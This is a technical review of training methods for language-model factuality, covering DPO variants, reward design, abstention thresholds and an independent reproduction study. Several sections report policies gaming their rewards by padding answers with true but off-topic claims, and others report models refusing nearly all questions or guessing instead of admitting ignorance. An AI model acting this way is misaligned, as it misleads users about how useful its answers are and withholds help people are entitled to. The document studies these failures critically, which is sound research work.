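Wang and colleagues reweight the existing training pairs, without deciding in advance which feature is spurious. They start with a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 of the Skywork pairs and sample many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that do better on a given training pair also tend to do better on some test comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the model's performance on those comparisons. They estimate this effect for every pair, using RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard settings as the tests. Then they solve for the weights that should make the reward model worse on the easy comparisons, where style favours the accurate response, and better on the hard ones, where style favours the inaccurate one. They swap the labels on the pairs with negative weights, about 5% of the total, and retrain from the start.

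| RM-Bench setting | All domains, before → after | Chat only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% → 73.6% | 90.5% → 65.5% |
| Normal | 70.6% → 69.1% | 73.2% → 74.3% |
| Hard | 42.4% → 56.6% | 29.9% → 65.9% |

On the chat set, which contains the factual pairs, the three scores are close together, as they should be when style has little influence. But the normal score, where the styles match, rose by only about one point. The new reward model is much less swayed by style, which helps a developer who wants accuracy, but the training gave it no new knowledge and it is hardly better at recognizing errors.

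The researchers both optimized for RM-Bench and tested on it, so part of the gain reflects fitting to that benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they used only to choose settings, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

Weighting pairs individually makes it possible to trace side effects to particular pairs. In the easy setting, reweighting lowered accuracy on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of a much longer answer. The method had given these pairs low weights, apparently because they look like evidence for preferring length. Restoring their normal weights reversed about two thirds of the drop without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. Reweighting by length alone did far worse than the full method, overcorrecting so much that accuracy was higher in the hard setting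 than in the easy one.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, which is a lot of compute for a dataset of this size, but the weights can be reused. They raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the chosen response contains false claims

With all of these methods, DPO still pushes every sentence in a response in the same direction, whether it is true or false. Suppose the chosen biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected biography has five of each. The label is right, but DPO raises the probability of the two false sentences in the chosen biography and lowers that of the five true ones in the rejected biography, so seven of the 20 sentences are pushed the wrong way.

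Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those seven out of the loss. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its sentences, so they keep only the terms that point the right way. If $\rho(s_i)$ is the change in the log-probability of sentence $s_i$, given the sentences before it, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{true }s_i\text{ in }y_w}\rho(s_i)\;-\sum_{\text{false }s_j\text{ in }y_l}\rho(s_j)\Big]\Big)$$

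In the example, training raises the probability of eight true sentences and lowers the probability of five false ones. The masked sentences remain in the text as context, so the policy may still learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

Gu and colleagues sampled answers to about 8,000 questions from Llama-3.1-8B. They used ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect errors in this kind of text, to label each sentence. For each question, they then paired the answer that had the highest share of correct sentences with the one that had the lowest. The table shows precision, in percent, on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data.

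| Training | Graded by ANAH-v2 | Graded by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| DPO without masking | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 |

Masking produces a gain of nine points when scored by the labeller and two points when scored with FActScore. The two-point gain is the safer estimate because FActScore was not used in the labelling.

The choice of labeller seems to matter at least as much as the mask. Gu and colleagues also trained the same model with FactTune, which uses ordinary DPO with labels from FActScore. The FactTune model scored 56.83 on ANAH-v2's scale, compared with 68.44 for unmasked DPO with ANAH-v2's labels. ANAH-v2's scale favours the model trained on its own labels, but the FactTune model also scored slightly lower on FActScore's scale, at 22.67.

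On biographies, which were outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised precision from 30.29% to 39.39%. Errors per biography fell by more than half, from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct facts also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. FactTune reached 37.97% precision and kept 15.93 correct facts per biography. Masking removes the penalty on true sentences in rejected responses, but it doesn't prevent the policy from learning to say less, because making fewer claims can still avoid penalties.

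The mask doesn't remove differences in source either. In one variant, Gu and colleagues gave the policy a reference document when it wrote the chosen responses and none when it wrote the rejected ones. Even with the mask, precision on ANAH-v2's scale fell to 39.43, ten points below the untrained model. The answers contained nearly twice as many correct sentences as before and nearly three times as many false ones. FLAME's pilot study had the same result with an older model. The false sentences that the annotator marked in the chosen responses can't explain the drop here, because the loss ignored them.

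### Labels for sentences and single facts

FactAlign, which raised precision in every test in the earlier comparison with ACPO, also uses sentence labels but doesn't use pairs. It extends the KTO training method, which treats each text as desirable or undesirable by itself, to sentences as well as whole responses. A developer therefore doesn't face the same problem of matching two texts. The model can still learn a style along with accuracy if the desirable sentences share one, for instance if they are vaguer than the undesirable ones.

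Sentence labels are still coarse because many sentences mix supported and unsupported claims, as Min and colleagues found. If a rejected sentence gives Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace correctly and his birth year wrongly, Mask-DPO penalizes both. Atomic preference pairs avoid this by comparing single facts, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955" over "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". The two statements can be identical apart from the fact, so they can hardly differ in style. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, added pairs of this kind to ordinary response pairs and reported better factuality, including on kinds of question that the training data didn't cover. However, a single statement is unlike the long answers that users ask for, so atomic pairs can teach the policy which year to give but not whether to mention the year at all.

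Finer labels often need no extra checking, because a pipeline such as FActScore already produces a verdict on every claim before it averages the verdicts into one score. But they do require more trust in each verdict. If a rejected response contains 30 claims and the checker accepts 15, about 20 are actually supported at the error rates that Amatya and colleagues measured for VeriScore. DPO penalizes all 30. A claim-level mask would penalize only the 15 that the checker rejected, about five of which are supported. The share of penalized claims that are true would fall from two thirds to about one third. That is still a large share, so a developer who can recheck only some verdicts should start with the rejections.

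When only a limited number of questions can be checked, the other option is to spread them over more topics. Gu and colleagues compared two training sets of 2,682 questions each. Mask-DPO scored 65.04 on ANAH-v2's scale when trained on three questions on each of 894 topics, and 69.03 when trained on one question on each of 2,682 topics.

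## How should accuracy be weighed against detail, relevance and admitting ignorance?

Even if every claim is labeled correctly, a developer still has to choose between the two biographies described earlier, one with 18 true claims and 2 false ones, the other with 6 true claims and no false ones. The choice depends on how the developer turns these counts into a score.

| Score | Longer biography | Shorter biography | Chosen |
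|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.90 | 1.00 | Shorter |
| Detail level | 18 | 6 | Longer |
| True claims, minus 3 per error | 12 | 6 | Longer |
| True claims, minus 9 per error | 0 | 6 | Shorter |
| F1@6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Shorter |
| F1@20 | 0.90 | 0.46 | Longer |

The last two rows use F1@K, which Amatya and colleagues report alongside precision. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the number of facts the reader wants, which can't be determined from the two texts.

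A penalty per error shows most directly what the developer is trading. If each true claim earns one point and each false one costs $L$ points, the longer biography scores $18-2L$ and wins whenever $L$ is below 6. Adding one more claim, with probability $p$ of being true, changes the expected score by $p-L(1-p)$. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore favours any claim that is more than 50% likely to be true, a penalty of 3 requires 75%, and a penalty of 9 requires 90%. The break-even penalty of 6 corresponds to 86%, the share of the longer biography's 14 additional claims that are true. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the use, and it may be acceptable for a pub quiz but not for a drug leaflet.

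Precision sets no fixed threshold for how confident the policy should be before adding a claim. An extra claim raises expected precision whenever it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the text. For example, a claim with a 90% chance of being true lowers the expected precision of a biography that is 95% right, but a claim with a 40% chance raises it for a biography that is 30% right. The threshold is therefore lowest on the subjects that the policy knows least about.

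### Separate pairs for accuracy and helpfulness

Lin and colleagues' full FLAME recipe uses separate preference pairs for accuracy and helpfulness and combines them in DPO training, without setting an explicit penalty for errors. Before DPO, they used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2 70B on human-written answers to instructions that don't call for facts, and on the model's own answers to those that do. To generate the model's own answers, they sampled ten responses from the original model, with five similar instructions and their human answers in the prompt as examples.

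The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each prompt and grades how well each one follows the instruction. These grades determine the ordinary pairs. For fact-seeking prompts, the claim-checking pipeline also measures each response's factual precision, which determines the accuracy pairs. The same response can be preferred in one kind of pair and rejected in the other.

The table shows results on 183 biographies. The win rate is for 805 general instructions, against the model in the second row.

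| Fine-tuning answers | DPO pairs | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human | Ordinary | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human | Accuracy | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Human and own | None | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| Human and own | Ordinary | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 50.4% |
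| Human and own (full recipe) | Both | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on ordinary pairs made the judge prefer the model much more often, but it also lengthened the model's biographies by 22% and added eight errors to each. Training on accuracy pairs alone removed three errors per biography, but the win rate was more than nine points lower than with ordinary pairs. The full recipe, which uses both kinds of pairs, beat ordinary training on every measure, although its win rate was only 37.7% when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it.

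On biographies, most of the full recipe's 5.6-point gain over ordinary training came from the change in fine-tuning, which added 4.0 points, while the accuracy pairs added 1.6. The pairs helped more on 241 fact-seeking instructions of other kinds, adding 4.8 points, compared with 2.3 from the change in fine-tuning.

The full recipe's biographies still contain more errors than correct claims. During DPO, they gained an average of 6 correct claims and 9 errors, so only about 40% of the net added claims were correct. By the formula above, this is an improvement only if the penalty for an error is less than two thirds of the credit for a correct claim. Lin and colleagues never chose a penalty, but their mixture of preference pairs implied one.

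With the full recipe, the model sensibly wrote less about lesser-known people, a pattern the averages hide. For Marianne McAndrew, an actor about whom little is written, the model trained on ordinary pairs wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the one trained with the full recipe wrote a short one. For Ji Sung, a much better-known actor, both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

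### A reward with three terms

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* instead combines the goals in a single formula, which scores responses during online reinforcement learning. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first reasons and then answers. A response in the wrong format scores −1. Any other response, with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, scores

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J$$

Amatya and colleagues point out that adding one to the denominator of the first term also rewards detail. A response with a single true claim scores 0.50 on this term, and one with 50 true claims scores 0.98.

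The second term rewards detail directly, with diminishing returns. The logarithms for the two biographies differ by almost exactly 1, so this term favours the longer one by about 0.01 when $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.10 when $\lambda=0.1$.

The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. A language model compares the new answer with one from the untrained policy, and $J$ is 1 if it rates the new answer higher and 0 otherwise. With $\mu=0.1$, winning this comparison adds ten times as much as the longer biography's extra detail does at the lower setting of $\lambda$, and about the same amount at the higher setting.

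The researchers trained a policy with each combination of terms. The figures are averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers, and the win rate is against the untrained policy.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
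| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail at 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail at 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the highest precision by almost five points, and its 38.3 supported claims are second only to the 44.2 in the last row. But it has the lowest win rate, because it earned the reward by adding general statements rather than more facts about the subject. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy from an early experiment said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such general statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail.

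Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised win rate by almost 11 points. The researchers chose that version as their main model, so the reward used for their headline results has no separate term for detail. The relevance term only partly solves the problem, since Amatya and colleagues found that the reward still gives credit for true claims that are off topic.

Labelling pairs by precision or detail level has the same loophole. If the chosen response answers a question about a lawyer with facts about immigration law, the pair will teach the policy to change the subject, even if every claim is labelled correctly. Counting only the claims that help answer the question would remove this incentive, but it would require one more judgment per claim.

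Win rate helps guard against irrelevant answers, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. The same paper compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, with Qwen 2.5 32B, a non-reasoning model. QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points lower, yet the judge preferred its answers 68% of the time. When accuracy training lowers a policy's win rate, some of the drop may therefore come from removing attractive false details that the judge had rewarded.

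### Fixed pairs or online training?

The researchers also trained a policy with DPO on the 3,700 pairs described earlier. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% from online training, and it gave slightly less detail (25.7 supported claims against 29.0). But its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for online training.

The paper credits both its reward and the use of fresh responses for online training's 16.6-point advantage over fixed pairs. The comparison can't separate the two, because the online reward included relevance and the labels on the pairs didn't. A fairer comparison uses the online policy trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. This reduces the gap to 5.7 points, so about two thirds of the original difference is associated with the relevance term.

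Even the smaller gap may not be due to online training itself. The pairs had to be similar in length, while the online reward had no such restriction and gave slight credit for detail. DPO still needs to be tested on pairs whose labels also take relevance into account. FLAME comes closest to this test. Adding ordinary pairs to the accuracy pairs raised the win rate from 40.8% to 51.7% without online training.

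### What is "I don't know" worth?

The scores so far handle declining to answer badly or not at all. A response that declines makes no claims, so it scores zero on the first two terms of the online reward, while a biography with three true claims out of ten scores 0.27 on the first term alone. If every claim the policy could make about an obscure person has a 30% chance of being true, the expected first term rises from 0.15 for one claim to 0.29 for thirty, so the policy gets the most reward by writing at length even when it has little accurate information about the person.

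Ordinary preference labels probably also favor false answers over honest refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses from an AI system. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Declining some questions did not make people trust the system's other answers more. Participants rated single responses, but raters who chose between pairs by satisfaction would often prefer a false answer to an honest refusal.

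Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that benchmarks create a similar incentive. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and "I don't know" has a score of zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of grading. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when $p>t$, which is the same rule as for an extra claim in a biography.

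In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They gave four leading models of late 2025 a simple safeguard, which was to answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

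| Model | No penalty for errors | One point off per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who deducted a point per error would adopt it for all four. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the model could adjust its guessing to the stakes to some extent. But when the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question.

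The experiment shows which system a benchmark favours, but not that benchmarks cause models to make things up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the narrower claim that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but set the wrong incentives. Nahar's results suggest that even if every benchmark were repaired, labels based on user satisfaction could still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

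### Setting the threshold

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, put a price on abstention in training. In their online reward, a correct answer earns 2 points, declining earns 1, and a wrong answer costs 1. A policy with probability $p$ of being right should answer when

$$2p-(1-p)>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

If a correct answer scores $c$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above $(a-w)/(c-w)$. Ranking correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers doesn't determine this threshold, which could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

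KnowRL's threshold for answering rather than refusing is exactly a two-thirds chance of being correct only if the rest of the reward is equal for both choices. The reward also includes one point for correct formatting and up to one point for the share of supported facts in the policy's reasoning. If the reasoning behind an answer earns 0.6 points more than the reasoning behind a refusal, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being correct is above about 47%.

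The table shows results on 300 SimpleQA questions for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and two versions that the researchers trained with DPO for comparison. Some of the figures follow from others in their results.

| Training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| KnowRL, +1 for declining | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| KnowRL, −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
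| DPO, a stronger model's answers chosen | 88.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| DPO, its own more factual answers chosen | 59.7% | 38.7% | 1.7% |

Rewarding abstention turned a fifth of the answers from wrong to "I don't know" without changing the number of right ones. When declining scored the same as a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering fell to zero and the benefit disappeared. Preference pairs built from the model's own responses did nearly as well as KnowRL. Pairs that favoured a stronger model's answers made the model guess more.

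The trained policy still attempted 59% of the questions and got under 3% of those right, although its reward favored answering only when the chance of being right was above two thirds. A reward can favor caution, but the policy also has to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. The policy got five of 300 questions right both before and after training, so this test can't show whether it learned to do that or just declined more often. Some of Amatya's attempts to retrain KnowRL ended with a policy that refused almost everything.

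Larger models may manage the trade-off better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Its most promising results came from mathematics problems, where a model can check its work in ways that don't apply to recalled facts such as birthdays.

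### Pairs that teach when to decline

Pairs can encode a threshold too. In an early experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each trivia question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They then built pairs in both directions:

- For a known question, a correct answer is chosen and "I don't know" is rejected.
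- For an unknown question, "I don't know" is chosen and a wrong answer is rejected.

The known questions prevent blanket refusal. If the dataset contained only unknown questions, the refusal would always be the chosen response, and the policy could reduce its loss by refusing every question. Including both kinds isn't quite enough if one far outnumbers the other. With 800 unknown questions and 200 known ones, the refusal is chosen 600 more times than it is rejected, so the first DPO step favours refusing in general. Giving each known pair four times the weight would roughly cancel this effect, by the same arithmetic as Style-Debiased DPO.

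Before DPO, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half the questions, using the refusal as the answer to every question it couldn't answer. This made it decline many questions it could answer, but DPO on pairs from the other half reduced the problem. They also included a fine-tuning term for the chosen response in the DPO loss, because without it the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal properly. At best, the model correctly answered or rightly declined 79% of the test questions.

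If the threshold is ten right answers out of ten, a question that the policy gets right nine times counts as unknown, so the pairs teach it to withhold an answer that is probably correct. A stricter threshold can also make the results look better, because more questions count as unknown and refusing them counts as correct. A developer who accepts KnowRL's reward values would set the threshold at seven out of ten.

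A dataset may not need a single confidence threshold for every user. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on data for all ten thresholds, with the required confidence stated in the prompt. The same approach would work for preference pairs. If the policy is right seven times out of ten, its correct answer can be preferred to "I don't know" when the prompt sets the threshold at 50%, and "I don't know" can be preferred to its wrong answers when the threshold is 90%. Always answering or always refusing would fit only one of these pairs, so the policy has to take the threshold into account.

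When no reference answers exist, agreement between a model's sampled answers can stand in for correctness. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) labels an answer as preferred over a refusal if more than half of the samples agree, and labels the refusal as preferred if fewer do. Like other confidence labels, this method counts a misconception as knowledge if the model repeats it consistently, and the resulting preference pair trains the policy not to admit doubt.

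When a model can retrieve documents, whether it should admit ignorance depends on what they contain as well as on what it can answer unaided. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) sorts questions by whether the model can answer them without retrieval and whether the retrieved documents contain the answer. "I don't know" is the chosen response only when neither is true. In the other three cases, the reference answer is chosen and "I don't know" is among the rejected responses, which trains the model to answer when it can do so unaided, even if the search results are poor.

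All these schemes are for questions with one short answer. In a biography, the policy can abstain partially, by leaving out a doubtful date or writing "in autumn" instead of inventing a day. A penalty per error handles this without a special rule, because an omitted claim scores zero and a false one scores less. But a complete refusal also scores zero, which can be higher than the score of a long biography with many errors. Even with a penalty of only 1 per error, the average biography from the full FLAME recipe scores 25.9 − 28.5 = −2.6, which is lower than the score for "I don't know".

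Blanket refusal could return if the only candidates for an obscure person are long, mostly false biographies and a refusal. The refusal then wins every time, and the policy is never rewarded for giving the two or three facts it was sure of. The developer can also ask the policy for short answers limited to what it is confident about, and include them among the candidates. It also helps to count refusals on questions that the policy used to answer correctly. Nahar and colleagues cite a result from *HalluLens* in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

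## Do models trained on such data become more accurate?

Most of the gains described so far were reported by researchers testing their own methods, using models, prompts and metrics they chose. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent check of five methods. FLAME produced a modest accuracy gain in a setup close to the original. When they applied all five methods to one newer model, no method based on fixed training data made it significantly more accurate.

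FLAME and FactAlign both train on responses collected and labelled in advance. FLAME uses preference pairs, while FactAlign labels each response and sentence separately and collects new responses between rounds. KnowRL, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, use online reinforcement learning. FLAME is therefore the only method in the study that uses preference pairs, but the online methods help show whether fixed data is the weak point.

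The researchers first rebuilt each method with its original model, data and metric, as far as they could. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of the five methods and ran the same four tests on every version.

### FLAME in its original setup

The table compares the published results for Llama-2 70B with the retrained ones. The win rate is against the model in the second row.

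| Training | FActScore, published | FActScore, retrained | Win rate, published | Win rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning and DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The full recipe scored 54.2 in the reproduction, compared with 47.9 in the original. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning and DPO fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, because the ordinary models scored about nine points higher in the reproduction.

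Most of that 2.6-point lead appeared during DPO. Ordinary DPO lowered the FActScore by 2.3 points, while FLAME's mixture of ordinary and accuracy pairs lowered it by only 0.4. The accuracy pairs may therefore have prevented most of the drop caused by ordinary pairs, though the two DPO runs also started from different models. The lead was similar on other fact-seeking instructions (2.5 points), but on FAVA, a third set of prompts, the full recipe scored 0.6 points lower than ordinary training. In Lin and colleagues' published results, the full recipe was 6.0 points ahead on FAVA.

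Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the finding that training for accuracy preserves helpfulness. Their retrained model's win rate was 37.7%, or 38.6% after correcting for length, compared with the published 51.2%. Part of the shortfall arose before DPO, since FLAME's fine-tuning had already produced a lower win rate than ordinary fine-tuning. They had to replace Lin's unreleased reward models and a judge that OpenAI had retired, and they trained each model only once, so they can't say what caused the difference.

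### FactAlign with and without ordinary preference data

Amatya and colleagues found their clearest positive result with FactAlign's released Llama-3 8B model. On 190 LongFact prompts, they compared it with the model it was trained from, using SAFE to check the claims. The trained model made more supported claims per response (32.4 against 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 against 14.7). Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published rise from 71.9% to 78.5%. The training labels came from Wikipedia, but the gain also appeared when the evidence came from web search, so the model hadn't merely learned to match one source.

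Retraining was less successful. The original experiment with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, while the retrained version lost 2.6 points. However, Amatya and colleagues left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes with its accuracy labels. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, had already shown that the method fails without it. Their results after one round of training separate the two kinds of data:

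| Data used after fine-tuning | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Accuracy labels only | 61.3 | 65.7% |
| General preference data only | 68.9 | 69.9% |
| Both | 77.1 | 78.4% |

Training on either kind of data alone lowered precision, but training on both raised it slightly. Huang and Chen observed that models trained without the general data often repeated themselves. The failed retraining therefore confirms that accuracy labels need to be combined with other data, but it doesn't test the full method.

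The published F1 gain also overstates the improvement in accuracy. After three rounds, the Gemma model made 135 claims per response instead of 67, while precision rose by 2.2 points. F1@100 rewards a model for approaching 100 claims, so most of the 25-point gain came from making more claims at nearly the same precision.

### The online methods in their original setups

KnowRL's released model shows how an accuracy score can rise while a model gives fewer correct answers. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its score rose from 2.00% to 5.71% after training, in line with the published gain. But the metric excludes questions the model declines to answer, and the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Correct answers fell from nine out of about 449 attempted to two out of 35.

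FAITH's reinforcement-learning stage raised average precision by 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 points in the published version without its final retrieval stage. The retrained model never declined a question, although the method was partly meant to teach it when to decline.

The FactGRPO run used 400 training steps, about a tenth as many as the original. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other fact-seeking instructions, while the number of supported claims fell. The researchers had predicted that such a short run would produce a far smaller gain than the published one, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

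### One model, four tests

To compare the methods on a common basis, Amatya and colleagues kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct frozen in each method's final training stage and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They tested the models on 495 biographies and the 253 fact-seeking instructions in Alpaca-Fact, and used VeriScore to check the claims. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

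The filtered columns show precision when a language model also removes claims irrelevant to the prompt. The last column is the share of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Supported claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Filtered | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Filtered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
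| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

FLAME and FactAlign score within about two points of the untrained model in every precision and accuracy column. On SimpleQA, FLAME answered a larger share of its attempted questions correctly (21.5% against 18.1%), but only because it attempted fewer. It answered 3.2% of all the questions correctly, compared with 3.4% before training.

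According to the study's abstract, no method significantly outperformed the untrained model on this benchmark. The detailed results contain two exceptions, both for online methods on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision was significantly higher, but its typical biography was a single very short sentence. FactGRPO's F1@20 rose significantly, from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers required 23 facts for full recall instead of 20. FactGRPO also had significantly higher precision when they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web. The abstract's claim is therefore slightly too strong, but none of the exceptions involves fixed preference data.

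A model can improve slightly without the result being statistically significant. KnowRL's 3.6-point drop in precision on Alpaca-Fact wasn't significant, so a rise of two or three points, about the size of FLAME's lead over ordinary training at 70B, could easily have gone undetected.

The comparison is also a harder test than the original FLAME experiment. Lin and colleagues started from a model without instruction training and compared their method with ordinary training of the same model. Meta had already instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a method had to improve on a finished model.

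The online methods did no better overall than those using fixed data, so fixed data doesn't seem to be the weak point. The last training stage made little difference for either group, changing short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-form precision by less than three points. The largest losses came from online methods whose earlier supervised stage had changed the form of the answers. FAITH's fine-tuning data consists of short answers, and training on it cut the average biography from 274 words to three. After FactGRPO's training, answers to SimpleQA questions were almost five times as long.

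A change of format can also lower a model's score without any loss of knowledge. For example, in Yamamoto and Kawahara's ordinary DPO runs, the grading program could read an answer in only 59% to 84% of the responses. They tracked accuracy on the readable answers separately, and any developer comparing such models should do the same.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

Amatya and colleagues blame the weak results mainly on rewards that favour format, length or brevity over relevant facts. They scored the models' responses with each method's reward. Under FLAME's reward, the model trained with FLAME scored slightly lower per thousand words than the untrained model, so training on labels from that reward had not raised even the reward itself.

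FactGRPO's reward counts any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. One version of the model, trained without the reward's relevance term, was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Including the relevance term would add at most 0.1 to the reward. In the rerun with the full reward, it contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

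The loophole is real, but there is weaker evidence that training taught the model to exploit it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contain true but irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the methods that write long answers. Based on supported-claim counts before and after filtering, irrelevant claims make up about 11% of FactGRPO's supported claims in biographies and 12% of the untrained model's, but on Alpaca-Fact the shares are 25% and 20%. A run with a tenth of the training may have been too short for the model to learn to add irrelevant claims. The original researchers did see this behavior in their own experiments, which is why they added the relevance term.

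### How much the measurements move

Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that write long answers. These figures are upper bounds, because the language model that judged relevance was too strict. Where the two human annotators agreed, the model was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

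The switch from web evidence to Wikipedia, described earlier, had an even larger effect. Other choices also mattered:

- Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's score from 41.6% to 46.6%.
- Raising the number of facts needed for full recall from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 score on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331.
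- Leaving out responses with no claims, instead of giving them a precision of zero, raised FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%.

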